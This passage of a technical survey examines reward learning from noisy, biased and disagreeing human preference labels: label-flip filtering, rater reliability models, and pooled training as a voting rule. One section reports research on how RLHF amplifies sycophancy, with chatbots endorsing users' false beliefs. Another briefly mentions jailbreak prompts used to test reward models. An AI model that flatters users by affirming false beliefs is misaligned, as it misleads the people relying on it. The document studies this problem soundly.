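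The threshold comes from a theorem. If every correct label has a loss of at most ρ, every flipped label has a loss of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)), which is roughly −ln ρ + ρ/2 when ρ is small. For ρ = 0.1, flipped labels have losses above 2.35 and are easy to separate. But if two clips are equally good, an accurate network gives either label a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. With ρ at 0.69, the lower bound for flipped labels is also 0.69, so the filter can catch mistakes on clear comparisons but can't separate flipped labels from correct ones on close comparisons.

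With 30% of labels reversed, Cheng and colleagues compared RIME with several additions to PEBBLE:

| Method | Walker | Quadruped | Button press | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE alone | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Label smoothing | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Absolute-error loss | 453 | 246 | 71% | 18% |
| Dropping the highest losses | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Dropping the labels with the highest losses brought much of the benefit, but this method had an advantage because it could drop at most 30% of the labels, which matched the true error rate. Like the mixture, the absolute-error loss, |label − predicted probability|, gives very surprising labels almost no influence. It helped a great deal on the button task but little on Walker. Cheng and colleagues did not test the mixture itself.

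The filter depends on a good starting estimate when labels are few. On Walker, with 1,000 labels, the filter alone raised the score from 431 to 457 and the better starting estimate alone raised it to 483, but the two together raised it to 741. On the button task, with 20,000 labels, the filter alone raised the success rate from 22% to 65%. RIME also needs plenty of labels when many are wrong. At a 30% error rate, halving the number of labels lowered its score to 493 on Walker and its success rate to 39% on the button task.

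### Random, shifted and crowd-sourced labels

Not every wrong label does the same damage. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model on ratings with seven levels, from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (much better). They corrupted some of the ratings in one of two ways, either replacing them with a random level or moving them one level up or down. These are the average accuracies on RewardBench, a test of whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher:

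| Share of ratings corrupted | Random level | Shifted one level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 80.4% | 82.8% |
| 50% | 75.7% | 82.9% |
| 75% | 72.2% | 80.8% |
| 100% | 53.2% | 84.6% |

Afsharrad and colleagues found that shifting every rating by one level did no measurable harm. They credit their method, which learns where one level ends and the next begins, with absorbing systematic bias. But the shifts went up or down with equal probability, so there was little systematic bias to absorb. A one-level shift also can't reverse a preference, since +1 becomes 0 or +2. A more demanding test would shift all ratings the same way, as a rater who always favours the first answer might.

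When 75% of ratings were random levels, about 57% of the ratings that had originally expressed a preference were still in the right direction, 32% were in the wrong direction and 11% had become ties. The model nevertheless ranked 72% of test pairs correctly. A reward model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from because random errors on different pairs largely cancel out.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PrefMoE*, added flips to labels from 100 crowd workers, which already contained an unknown number of errors. PrefMoE combines four reward networks and decides from each clip how much weight to give each one. They compared it with PrefMMT, the same design with a single network, and with a version of RIME for a fixed set of labels. These are average scores on six simulated walking and running tasks:

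| Method | Crowd labels | With 30% of labels flipped | Average loss per 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| PrefMoE | 84.3 | about 74 | 3.4 |
| PrefMMT | 77.4 | 57.0 | 6.8 |
| RIME | 67.3 | 59.8 | 2.5 |

RIME lost the least, as expected of a method designed to remove flips. Its lower starting score probably has little to do with filtering, because its network scores each moment of a clip separately while the other two process the whole sequence. The added flips raise the error rate by less than the share of labels flipped, since some of them correct wrong labels. If 20% of the crowd labels were wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random would bring the error rate to 38%, not 50%.

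A fairer test of the filter on people's own labels is to compare RIME with an ordinary network that also judges each moment separately. Without added flips, RIME scored 67.3 and the ordinary network 60.7 on the walking and running tasks, while on the robot-arm tasks they scored 62.5% and 62.7%. Yuan and colleagues argue that the filter discards informative close comparisons when labels are mostly sound, and that this lowered performance on most tasks with expert data. Their scores don't support the second claim, since RIME matched or beat the ordinary network on all three of those tasks. RIME scored 2 to 3 points lower on three of the five robot-arm tasks, which is weak evidence for their explanation. RIME also averages three networks, which may account for some of its gains.

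### What added flips can't show about people

When researchers test a method by randomly flipping correct labels, the errors fit the flip model by construction. Success on these labels doesn't show that people's errors are random flips, and a method that removes random flips well can do harm when errors follow another pattern.

Under the Boltzmann model, the share of raters who choose the worse answer shows how close the two answers are in reward. If a filter removes those raters' labels as mistakes, the remaining labels are unanimous, and a larger estimated reward gap always fits them better.

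Errors can also depend on the clips being compared. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, simulated raters who err more when two clips are similar, when the robot's joints apply very different amounts of force, or when the reward network's predictions are uncertain. They reversed 10% to 40% of the labels in three walking and running tasks. In some settings RIME did much worse than with uniform flips, and methods without a filter beat it in most. On Walker, however, errors linked to joint force did less harm than uniform ones.

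A filter can miss such errors for two reasons. If the same kind of clip always misleads the rater, the wrong labels are consistent, and the network learns them as a pattern. If the errors fall on close pairs, their losses are too similar to those of correct labels for a threshold to separate them. At a predicted gap of 0.2, for example, a correct label has a loss of 0.60 and a wrong one has a loss of 0.80.

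Some of these simulated raters are probably less accurate than real ones. The version based on the network's uncertainty always reverses the labels of the closest pairs, whereas a person who can't tell two clips apart should still be right about half the time.

Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who had no background in robotics. The students judged clips of the Hopper robot, and the researchers trained a separate robot on each student's labels. RIME learned to do repeated backflips from 100 labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE, although nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with an expert-written reward for the task. If those disagreements were random flips, the scaling in Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound suggests that 100 labels would be only about as useful as four clean ones. A robot is unlikely to learn a backflip from so few, so many of the disagreements were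 probably not random. The students may have erred mainly on close pairs, where mistakes do little harm, or they may have judged backflips by a sensible standard that differed from the experts' formula.

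## Errors that lean in one direction

Random mistakes push raters' choices towards 50/50, and a bias towards a particular kind of answer. When raters are biased, more labels make the algorithm more confident in a wrong conclusion.

Suppose raters follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1, except that they treat every extra hundred words as worth b = 0.5 units of reward:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(Δ + b(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B)))

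Here ℓ is an answer's length in hundreds of words. A short answer is better than its rival by 0.3, but the rival is a hundred words longer. To these raters the rival looks better by 0.2, so they choose it 55% of the time. A second group has no bias, but a tenth of its labels flip at random. It chooses the short answer 56% of the time. The table gives the chance that most labels favour the better answer:

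| Labels on this pair | Random flips | Length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 73% | 31% |
| 101 | 89% | 16% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

With few labels, the biased group sometimes gets the order right by luck. With many, it almost never does.

Given unlimited labels on many pairs, the Boltzmann fit to the biased group returns r + bℓ exactly. Because the fit is perfect, the bias can't be detected from the labels. If the bonus is large, filtering out surprising labels makes the error worse, because those labels come from raters who chose a good short answer despite the bonus.

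An analyst who estimates the effect of length and subtracts it may penalize useful detail, because extra words sometimes improve a response. If a hundred extra words add 0.2 in real value and the bias adds 0.5, the analyst can estimate only the combined effect of 0.7 from the labels, and subtracting all of it removes the 0.2 as well.

### From agreeable raters to an agreeable chatbot

Raters can give a similar bonus to answers that agree with the user. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces how such a bias passes from labels to a reward and then to a chatbot. The paper defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied.

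Suppose a chatbot endorses such a belief in 20% of its answers before training, and the learned reward is 0.5 higher for answers that agree with the belief than for answers that correct it. Training under a penalty of strength τ multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5/τ). With the same bias in the labels, the share of agreeing answers rises to 40% at τ = 0.5 and to 97% at τ = 0.1.

Real answers vary in other ways too, so Shapira and colleagues prove a general version:

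change in share of agreeing answers = Cov(g, e^(r/τ)) / E[e^(r/τ)]

Here g is 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 otherwise, and both the covariance and the average are over the starting model's answers. Agreement becomes more common if e^(r/τ) is higher on average for agreeing answers than for the others. When the penalty is strong, this amounts to comparing the average rewards of the two kinds of answer. When it is weak, the highest rewards have the most influence, so a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers have a lower average reward.

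Shapira and colleagues add that training has little to amplify if a chatbot almost never endorses false beliefs. That protection depends on how strongly training optimizes for reward. At τ = 0.1, a starting share of 0.1% would still grow to 13% in the example above.

They also work out which bias in the labels matters: the log-odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. If the Boltzmann model fits the raters, this average equals the difference in mean reward between agreeing and correcting answers. It can be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. For example, if raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth, they choose it 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds are −0.09 because the strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the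 other nine.

To see how often real rewards favor agreement, the researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average reward. They then had a chatbot produce several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers to choose from grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the rewards favored agreement and fell on the others.

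This is good evidence that the reward's lean towards agreement drives the chatbot's behaviour. It is weaker evidence about raters, because a reward model that can't identify the right answer could favour agreement even if its training labels were sound. Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier finding that people prefer answers matching the user's beliefs even after controlling for truthfulness. They suggest that raters may like supportive answers or may share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter much, labels should be most biased when the rater also wrote the prompt, but they don't test this prediction.

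The proposed remedy subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to keep agreement from becoming more common than it was before training. In the example, a penalty of 0.5 returns the share of agreeing answers to 20%. To apply the penalty, a developer must detect agreement and know which of the user's beliefs are false, and the preference labels don't provide either piece of information.

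### Why behaviour can't reveal the bias

Any attempt to infer a person's reward from their behaviour needs outside information. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward plus a planner, the rule that turns the reward into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both the reward and the planner.

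Without further assumptions, any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because one can always posit a planner that ignores the reward and does what the person does. Observing more behaviour doesn't help, because the result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Preferring simple explanations, as scientists do elsewhere, does not reliably separate a person's reward from its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Any sensible explanation of a person has a counterpart in which the sign of the reward is reversed and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it receives. For example, a person who wants money and is good at getting it behaves the same as one who hates money but always acts against that preference. The two reversals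 cancel, so both explanations predict identical behaviour, and the second program is longer by only about two minus signs.

If a rater picks A over B 88% of the time, the reward gap Δ could be 2 with β = 1, or −2 with β = −1 (the flipped case), because the product βΔ is the same in both.

Some absurd explanations are even simpler than the sensible one:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does what the person does, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere |
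| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three explanations contain little else. A sensible explanation must also specify where the person goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, where an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation would have to include that difference.

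The claim that sensible explanations are longer is a conjecture, supported by the complexity of human biases and the failure of past attempts to find a simple account. The flipped reward argument is more secure because it needs no such conjecture. Both depend on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the right explanation is a single character, but they would need to know that explanation first.

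In their poker example, Alice has a strong hand, Bob bets confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is better. These two rewards are exact negatives of each other. Seeing how she reached the decision could show which one she has, if an observer could tell which of her thoughts were about cards and which were about Bob.

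### Assumptions that break the tie

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inference needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People routinely judge each other's goals and errors, and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions.

The Boltzmann model used in reward learning already assumes that people choose what they prefer more often than not, because it requires β to be positive. This assumption rules out the flipped reward but not the length bonus, since if the bonus is small, a rater who overvalues length still chooses the better answer on most pairs.

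Another way to separate bias from reward is to observe people where the reward is known, as Ghosal and colleagues did to fit β̂. A team could measure the length bonus by showing raters two versions of the same answer, one with a hundred words of padding. If raters choose the padded version 62% of the time, b is about 0.5. This correction is accurate only if the team is right to assume that the padding is worthless.

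Correcting for the wrong bias can be worse than correcting for none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an algorithm that assumes a weakness for short-term pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

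Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated people moving through grids with rewards on seven squares, and trained a neural network to predict a person's moves from the rewards. One method first trained the network on 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards of 1,000 others. A second method, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to imitate perfect planners, then adjusted that network and the inferred rewards together. Both methods assume that a person has the same biases in every grid.

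The simulated people had one of five biases: two forms of inconsistency over time, short-sightedness, overconfidence and underconfidence. Averaged over the five, these are the shares of the maximum reward that an agent earned by acting on the inferred reward:

| Method | Biased | Biased and noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 86% | 55% |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choice | 75% | 84% |
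| Network, learns planner from known rewards | 87% | 93% |
| Network, learns planner without known rewards | 87% | 85% |
| Same, without the near-perfect start | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planning program, assumes perfect planning | 95% | 56% |

Learning the biases clearly helped only when people were also noisy and some rewards were known. For people without noise, it was no better than assuming perfect planning, and an exact planning program that ignored the biases did better than any of the networks. Shah and colleagues suggest that assuming perfect planning was workable here because a biased person who eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is. That wouldn't help with a rater who prefers long answers, because this bias changes which answer looks best.

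The version without the near-perfect start shows the impossibility result in practice. When the simulated person was a perfect planner, this version predicted 72% of the person's moves in new grids, compared with 64% for the version with that start, but the rewards it learned were nearly worthless.

### How wrong a model of people can be

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the learned reward gets worse as the model's error grows. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove an alarming result and a reassuring one, both for learning from demonstrations. They measure the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real choice probabilities, which is zero when the two match.

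The worst-case result applies when a person chooses from a continuous range, such as how hard to push a joystick. A hypothetical person's demonstrations can produce a squared reward error more than half the largest possible, however small the permitted divergence from the assumed model. This person overvalues tiny intervals around exactly the actions the algorithm observed. Because the intervals are so narrow, the probabilities of all other actions hardly change. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial and unlikely to arise in practice.

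The reassuring result limits the squared reward error to 2D/c, where D is the divergence at the true reward and c is the least curvature of the loss. With unlimited data, the fitted reward minimizes the average loss, and the loss at the true reward is at most D above that minimum. If the loss curves upwards by at least c everywhere, it rises by at least cd²/2 at a distance d from the minimum. So when d is the distance between the fitted and true rewards, cd²/2 can't exceed D. Hong and colleagues require the curvature in both the person's real choice rule and the assumed one, but curvature in the assumed one is enough for this version of the argument.

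The bound can also be worked out for comparisons. For a single pair under the Boltzmann model with β̂ = 1, the curvature is P(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance of choosing A. Suppose the rater answers at random 10% of the time and the algorithm ignores this:

| True gap | Divergence D | Least curvature c | Largest error allowed by the bound | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0064 | 0.105 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
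| 10 | 0.30 | 0.000045 | 115 | 7.1 |

The least curvature is the minimum over all gaps no larger in size than the true gap. The bound is tight for close comparisons, but it rules out almost nothing when choices are nearly certain, because the loss is almost flat there.

A bounded error can still be harmful. The length-biased raters at the start of this section differ from the Boltzmann model by a divergence of only 0.03 on that pair, and the resulting error of 0.5 is within the bound but reverses the order of the two answers.

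Hong and colleagues tested their result on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They recorded ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the ten players' pooled play, then gradually made the assumed model of the player more like this program. As they did so, the error in the inferred position of the pad shrank, with no sudden failures. This is encouraging, but the reward had only one unknown number, and the program imitated an average of ten people rather than one person.

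Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which errors are harmless. They call two rewards equivalent if both rank all policies in the same order or, in a looser version, if both have the same best policies. An assumed model is robust to a given kind of person if, with unlimited data from that person, it always leads to a reward equivalent to the true one. They prove that a model is robust in this sense exactly when the person behaves as the model predicts for some reward equivalent to the true one.

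For the stricter version, they also identify every change to a reward that preserves the ranking of policies. There are three kinds, which can be combined:

- Multiplying the reward by a positive number.
- Moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward.
- Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to each step, where γ is the discount factor and Φ is any score for states.

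A wrong β̂ is therefore tolerable, since it only rescales the reward. Some real biases are tolerable too. For example, a person might act as though each step towards a door earned extra credit in the form of potential shaping. Over an endless run, the credits cancel except for a term that depends on the starting point, which no policy can change. The learned reward is wrong but ranks policies correctly. A bonus for length is not tolerable, because it doesn't cancel in this way.

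Rescaling the reward doesn't affect an agent that simply maximizes it, but it changes how far training moves a chatbot from its starting point under a fixed penalty. A chatbot developer would therefore need a stricter definition of equivalent rewards, which Skalse and Abate's framework allows. The framework excludes people whose behaviour no reward could explain under the assumed model. This includes a rater who sometimes answers at random, because the reward gaps fitted to that rater's choices between A and B and between B and C don't sum to the gap between A and C.

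If β̂ is half the true β, the learned reward is twice as large as it should be. This is a substantial error by Hong and colleagues' measure but no error by Skalse and Abate's.

### When a known bias helps

A bias can make a person's behaviour more informative if the algorithm models the bias correctly. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, show this with simulated drivers who want to merge into a lane between two slower cars. Each driver has one of four possible weights on speed. Drivers who plan seven steps ahead all merge in much the same way. Drivers who plan only three steps ahead also merge, except those who care a lot about speed, who leave the road to overtake. Given how far ahead each driver planned, the algorithm gained 0.70 of a possible 1.39 nats of information about the weight from the three-step planners, and 0.004 from the seven-step planners.

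Errors from Boltzmann noise also reveal the size of a reward gap, but here the information comes from a systematic mistake. Chan and colleagues compared eight kinds of irrationality with perfect rationality in small random environments, and seven of them gave better inference at their best setting. Many other settings gave worse inference, so the result shows that a bias can improve inference, but not that a typical bias does.

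A length bonus could work the same way, even with a rater who never errs. Suppose the rater adds exactly 0.5 to an answer's score for every hundred words. If the rater prefers a short answer to one that is 200 words longer, but switches when the longer answer gets another 200 words of worthless padding, the short answer must be better by between 1 and 2 before the bonus.

This works only if the size of the bonus is known. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, treating a biased person as a Boltzmann chooser could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Modelling the right type of bias with the wrong strength was often still much better than assuming Boltzmann choice. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' bound, which allows large reward errors when the model of the person is very inaccurate.

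Chan and colleagues argue that even if all drivers behave alike, knowing the reward behind their behavior matters when circumstances change. A robot on a different road, or with different brakes, can't simply copy them.

### A bias that comes from the set of options

An algorithm can also introduce a bias when people have none. Suppose someone likes four paths equally, one on the left of an obstacle and three similar ones on the right. If this person first picks a side at random, half of the choices go left. Under the Boltzmann model, only a quarter would go left if the paths were equally good, so fitting the model gives the left path a reward that is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10, and more data only increases confidence in this false preference.

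Bobu and colleagues designed their model, LESS, to remove this error. It builds on an earlier economic model in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. LESS divides each option's weight by how crowded its neighbourhood is:

P(ξ chosen) ∝ e^(R(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

Here ξ is a path, R is its reward, and the sum of the similarities s runs over every available path, including ξ itself. Similarity is highest for paths with identical features and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. LESS automatically chooses the curve width that best describes how the available paths are spread out.

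In the example, the left path resembles only itself, so its sum is 1. If the three paths on the right count as identical, each has a sum of 3. Together they then have the same weight as the left path, so LESS predicts that half of the choices go left.

In their path experiment, described earlier, Bobu and colleagues could reject the Boltzmann prediction (p of about 0.01) but not the LESS prediction (p = 0.4). They calculated both predictions from the share of people who went left in the two-path group, and their test treated that share as exact even though it came from only 40 people. Allowing for the uncertainty in both groups raises the p-value for the Boltzmann prediction to about 0.08, so the human evidence against it is weaker than the published test suggests. Neither model predicted that people would slightly favour one of the three paths on the right.

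The correction also depends on choosing the right features. If the features leave out something people care about, LESS treats different paths as duplicates and gives them too little weight.

For comparisons between two options, LESS reduces to the ordinary logistic curve if its similarity sums include only those two. A is as similar to B as B is to A, so the two sums are equal and cancel.

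## Raters who differ in reliability or in taste

In most of the examples so far, every rater has the same reward and the same noise model. Real raters differ in how careful they are and in what they want. Both differences make labels conflict, and an algorithm that pools all the labels often can't distinguish the two.

### One error rate per rater

The simplest extension keeps a single reward but gives each rater k a separate parameter. Rater k picks A over B with probability σ(βₖΔ), or with probability (1 − εₖ)σ(Δ) + εₖ/2 if raters differ in how often they answer at random. The labels determine the ratios between the βₖ but, as with a single β, not the overall scale.

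To fit these parameters, an algorithm must know who gave each label. Suppose a tenth of the raters choose at random, the rest follow the Boltzmann model with β = 1, and everyone gives the same number of labels. The pooled labels then follow the random-choice mixture with ε = 0.1 exactly. An algorithm that knows who gave each label can ignore the random raters, while one that doesn't can only give less weight to surprising labels from anyone.

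Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rate in patient records when the right answers are unknown. Their method estimates the right answer to each question using current estimates of the raters' accuracy, then re-estimates each rater's accuracy from those answers, and repeats.

Suppose three raters judge the same 100 pairs. Raters 1 and 2 are each right 90% of the time, and rater 3 answers at random. On average, all three agree on 41 pairs, rater 3 is alone on another 41, and raters 1 and 2 are each alone on 9. The method can start by taking the majority's answer as right. After that, each vote has a weight of ln(a/(1 − a)), where a is the rater's estimated accuracy:

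| Round | Accuracy of raters 1 and 2 | Accuracy of rater 3 | Weight of rater 3's vote relative to rater 1's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 1 |
| 1 | 91% | 59% | 0.16 |
| 2 | 90.2% | 51.9% | 0.03 |
| 3 | 90.0% | 50.4% | 0.01 |

The majority vote overstates rater 3's reliability because rater 3 decides the result whenever the other two disagree, which happens on 18 pairs. By the third round, rater 3 has almost no influence, and the method treats those pairs as undecided. It is still right 90% of the time on average, the same as the majority vote, but it now identifies which answers are guesses.

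These labels aren't enough to determine how accurate raters 1 and 2 are. If rater 1 were perfect and rater 2 were right 82% of the time, the pattern of agreement would be the same. The method estimates 90% for both only because it starts by treating them equally. Labels from a third rater who did better than chance would resolve this.

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined this idea with the Bradley-Terry model. In their method, Crowd-BT, rater k picks A with probability

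ηₖσ(Δ) + (1 − ηₖ)σ(−Δ).

This is the flip model with a separate flip rate of 1 − ηₖ for each rater k. When ηₖ is at least 0.5, this flip rate is equivalent to a random-choice rate of 2(1 − ηₖ). Rater k's labels have no effect on the fit if ηₖ = 0.5, and the method reverses all of them if ηₖ = 0. It alternates between fitting the scores with the ηₖ held fixed and fitting the ηₖ with the scores held fixed.

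Reversing every score and replacing each ηₖ with 1 − ηₖ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the labels alone can't distinguish a ranking from its reverse. Chen and colleagues usually start with every ηₖ at 1, which assumes that most raters are right. In a simulation where the average ηₖ was one third, this produced a ranking with 11% of pairs in the right order. Setting the starting values from each rater's answers to five questions with known answers raised this to 90%.

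They also asked 624 people which of two texts was harder to read, and compared the resulting rankings with expert grade levels. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of pairs in the right order, versus 68.2% for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model and 68.6% for a model with a separate noise scale (in effect, βₖ) for each rater. The raters were fairly good, which left little to correct. Each gave only about 20 answers, so the estimates of individual reliability were also rough. Crowd-BT rated about half of the raters as perfect, but someone who flips 5% of labels has a 36% chance of flipping none in 20.

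### Which rater to ask

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) found in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* that asking a less reliable rater is often more informative than asking the most reliable one. Their algorithm is given each rater's β and keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. For each question, it calculates how accurate that distribution would be, on average, after each rater's answer, and selects the rater whose answer would make it most accurate.

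The best choice depends on what the algorithm doesn't know yet. In this example, the two possibilities in each row are equally likely:

| What the algorithm is unsure about | One answer from a rater with β = 1 | One answer from a rater with β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether A is better or worse than B by 1 | 0.16 bits | 1.00 bits |
| Whether A is better than B by 0.5 or by 2 | 0.07 bits | 0.003 bits |

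The less reliable rater is more useful in the second row because errors show how large a gap is, and the reliable rater makes almost no errors in either case.

Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 raters, with β from 0 to 4, who compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. Across 100 questions, their algorithm for choosing which rater to ask learned the reward more accurately than algorithms that always asked the most reliable rater, picked raters at random or always asked a rater with β = 1. It began with reliable raters and moved to less reliable ones as its estimate of the reward became more certain.

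The simulation may exaggerate the benefit. Typical reward gaps between these restaurants were in the tens, so even a rater with β = 1 was nearly perfect. The result also depends on errors becoming rarer as the gap grows. Lapses, in which a rater answers by coin flip, are equally common at every gap, so a rater who lapses more often is never more informative than an otherwise identical one who lapses less. If a system needs only the order of the options, knowing the size of the gap adds little.

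Barnett and colleagues assume that the algorithm knows every β and that all raters share one reward. In a follow-up, *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (2023), Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues also model raters' expertise and cost, and let the algorithm decide when a question is worth asking.

### When consistent people disagree

Suppose that raters never make mistakes, but 60% prefer A and 40% prefer B. A single Boltzmann model with β̂ = 1 fits this with a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. It would learn the same gap if everyone slightly preferred A and chose B by mistake 40% of the time. If a system trained on this reward always gave A, 40% of people in the first case would consistently get the answer they like less, while nobody in the second case would mind much which answer they got.

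Training under a weak penalty amplifies this gap, as it does with sycophancy. If the two answers start out equally likely, the trained chatbot gives A 60% of the time at τ = 1 and 98% of the time at τ = 0.1. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point out that when opinion is split almost evenly, always giving the majority's answer fails nearly half of the people every time, while varying the answer fails everyone about half of the time.

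With three options, pooling raters can completely hide their firm opinions. Suppose one rater ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two thirds of the raters then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Dong and colleagues use these proportions to show that no single reward can fit pooled preferences that form a cycle. If the dataset contains each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three options the same score, as it would if the raters had chosen by flipping coins.

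### Pooled training as a voting rule

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe how such disagreements affect a reward model trained on pooled labels. They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is. They prove that, if the dataset contains every pair equally often and the reward function is flexible enough, the learned reward ranks options by their average win rate against the others. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower.

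The proof uses the condition that holds where the loss is lowest. For each option a,

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a chosen over b),

where both sums run over all the other options b. The left side is larger for options with higher rewards, so the order of the rewards must match the order of the win rates on the right. A small penalty on large rewards doesn't change this.

Ranking by win rate can differ from ranking by average utility. In an example from their proofs, three groups of people value three options as follows:

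| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 30% of people | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10% of people | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Average win rate | 60% | 65% | 25% |
| Fitted reward | 1.03 | 1.17 | 0 |

A has by far the highest average utility and wins a majority against each of the others. But the fit ranks B first, because B beats C 90% of the time and A beats C only 60% of the time. Without C, the fit would rank A first. An extra option can change the learned order of A and B even in pairwise data, where it doesn't affect how anyone chooses between them.

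The result also gives raters a reason to lie. If the largest group falsely said that C was better than B, B's win rate would fall to 35% and A, the group's favourite, would come first.

The theorem depends on how the dataset is built. If most comparisons were between A and B, the fit would favour A. Dong and colleagues cite another result showing that when a single evaluator labels each pair, training follows the majority instead.

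Pooling can particularly disadvantage a minority with a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the US. Suppose the information lowers utility by 1 for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. Including it raises average utility by 1.2, but users who never err would choose the response without it in 80% of comparisons. If they are Boltzmann raters with β = 1, their error rates reflect some of the difference in stakes, but they still choose the response without it in 58% of comparisons.

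When raters differ in taste, no algorithm can always determine from comparisons alone which option is better on average. Suppose half of the raters think B is better than A by 3, and the other half think it is worse by 1. B is then better on average. If the first half instead think B is better by 1 and the other half think it is worse by 3, B is worse on average. Error-free raters split evenly in both cases, so their comparisons don't distinguish one from the other.

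Average utility is also a controversial goal. It requires comparing the strength of different people's preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. They also prove that pooling ranks options in the same order as average utility when hidden context acts like independent noise with the same distribution for every option.

### Separating taste from error

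The most direct way to tell taste from error is to ask the same rater the same question twice. If 60% of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B, two random raters agree 52% of the time, but a rater asked twice always gives the same answer. If everyone weakly prefers A and independently chooses it 60% of the time, both agreement rates are 52%. A stable bias also produces consistent answers, so this check can't distinguish it from taste.

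Some methods try to manage without repeated questions or rater identities. Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each answer a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the probability of choosing A is

Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. A wide range suggests that something the model can't see affects how people judge the answer.

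They tested this on a dataset where some labels were for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. The original prompts made the criterion easy to guess, so they had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite criterion. They then tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of pairs. A version of their method that assigns probabilities to ten reward levels did worse, at 32%, when they compared average rewards. When they instead compared the low end of each answer's reward range, the rate fell to 13%, and accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

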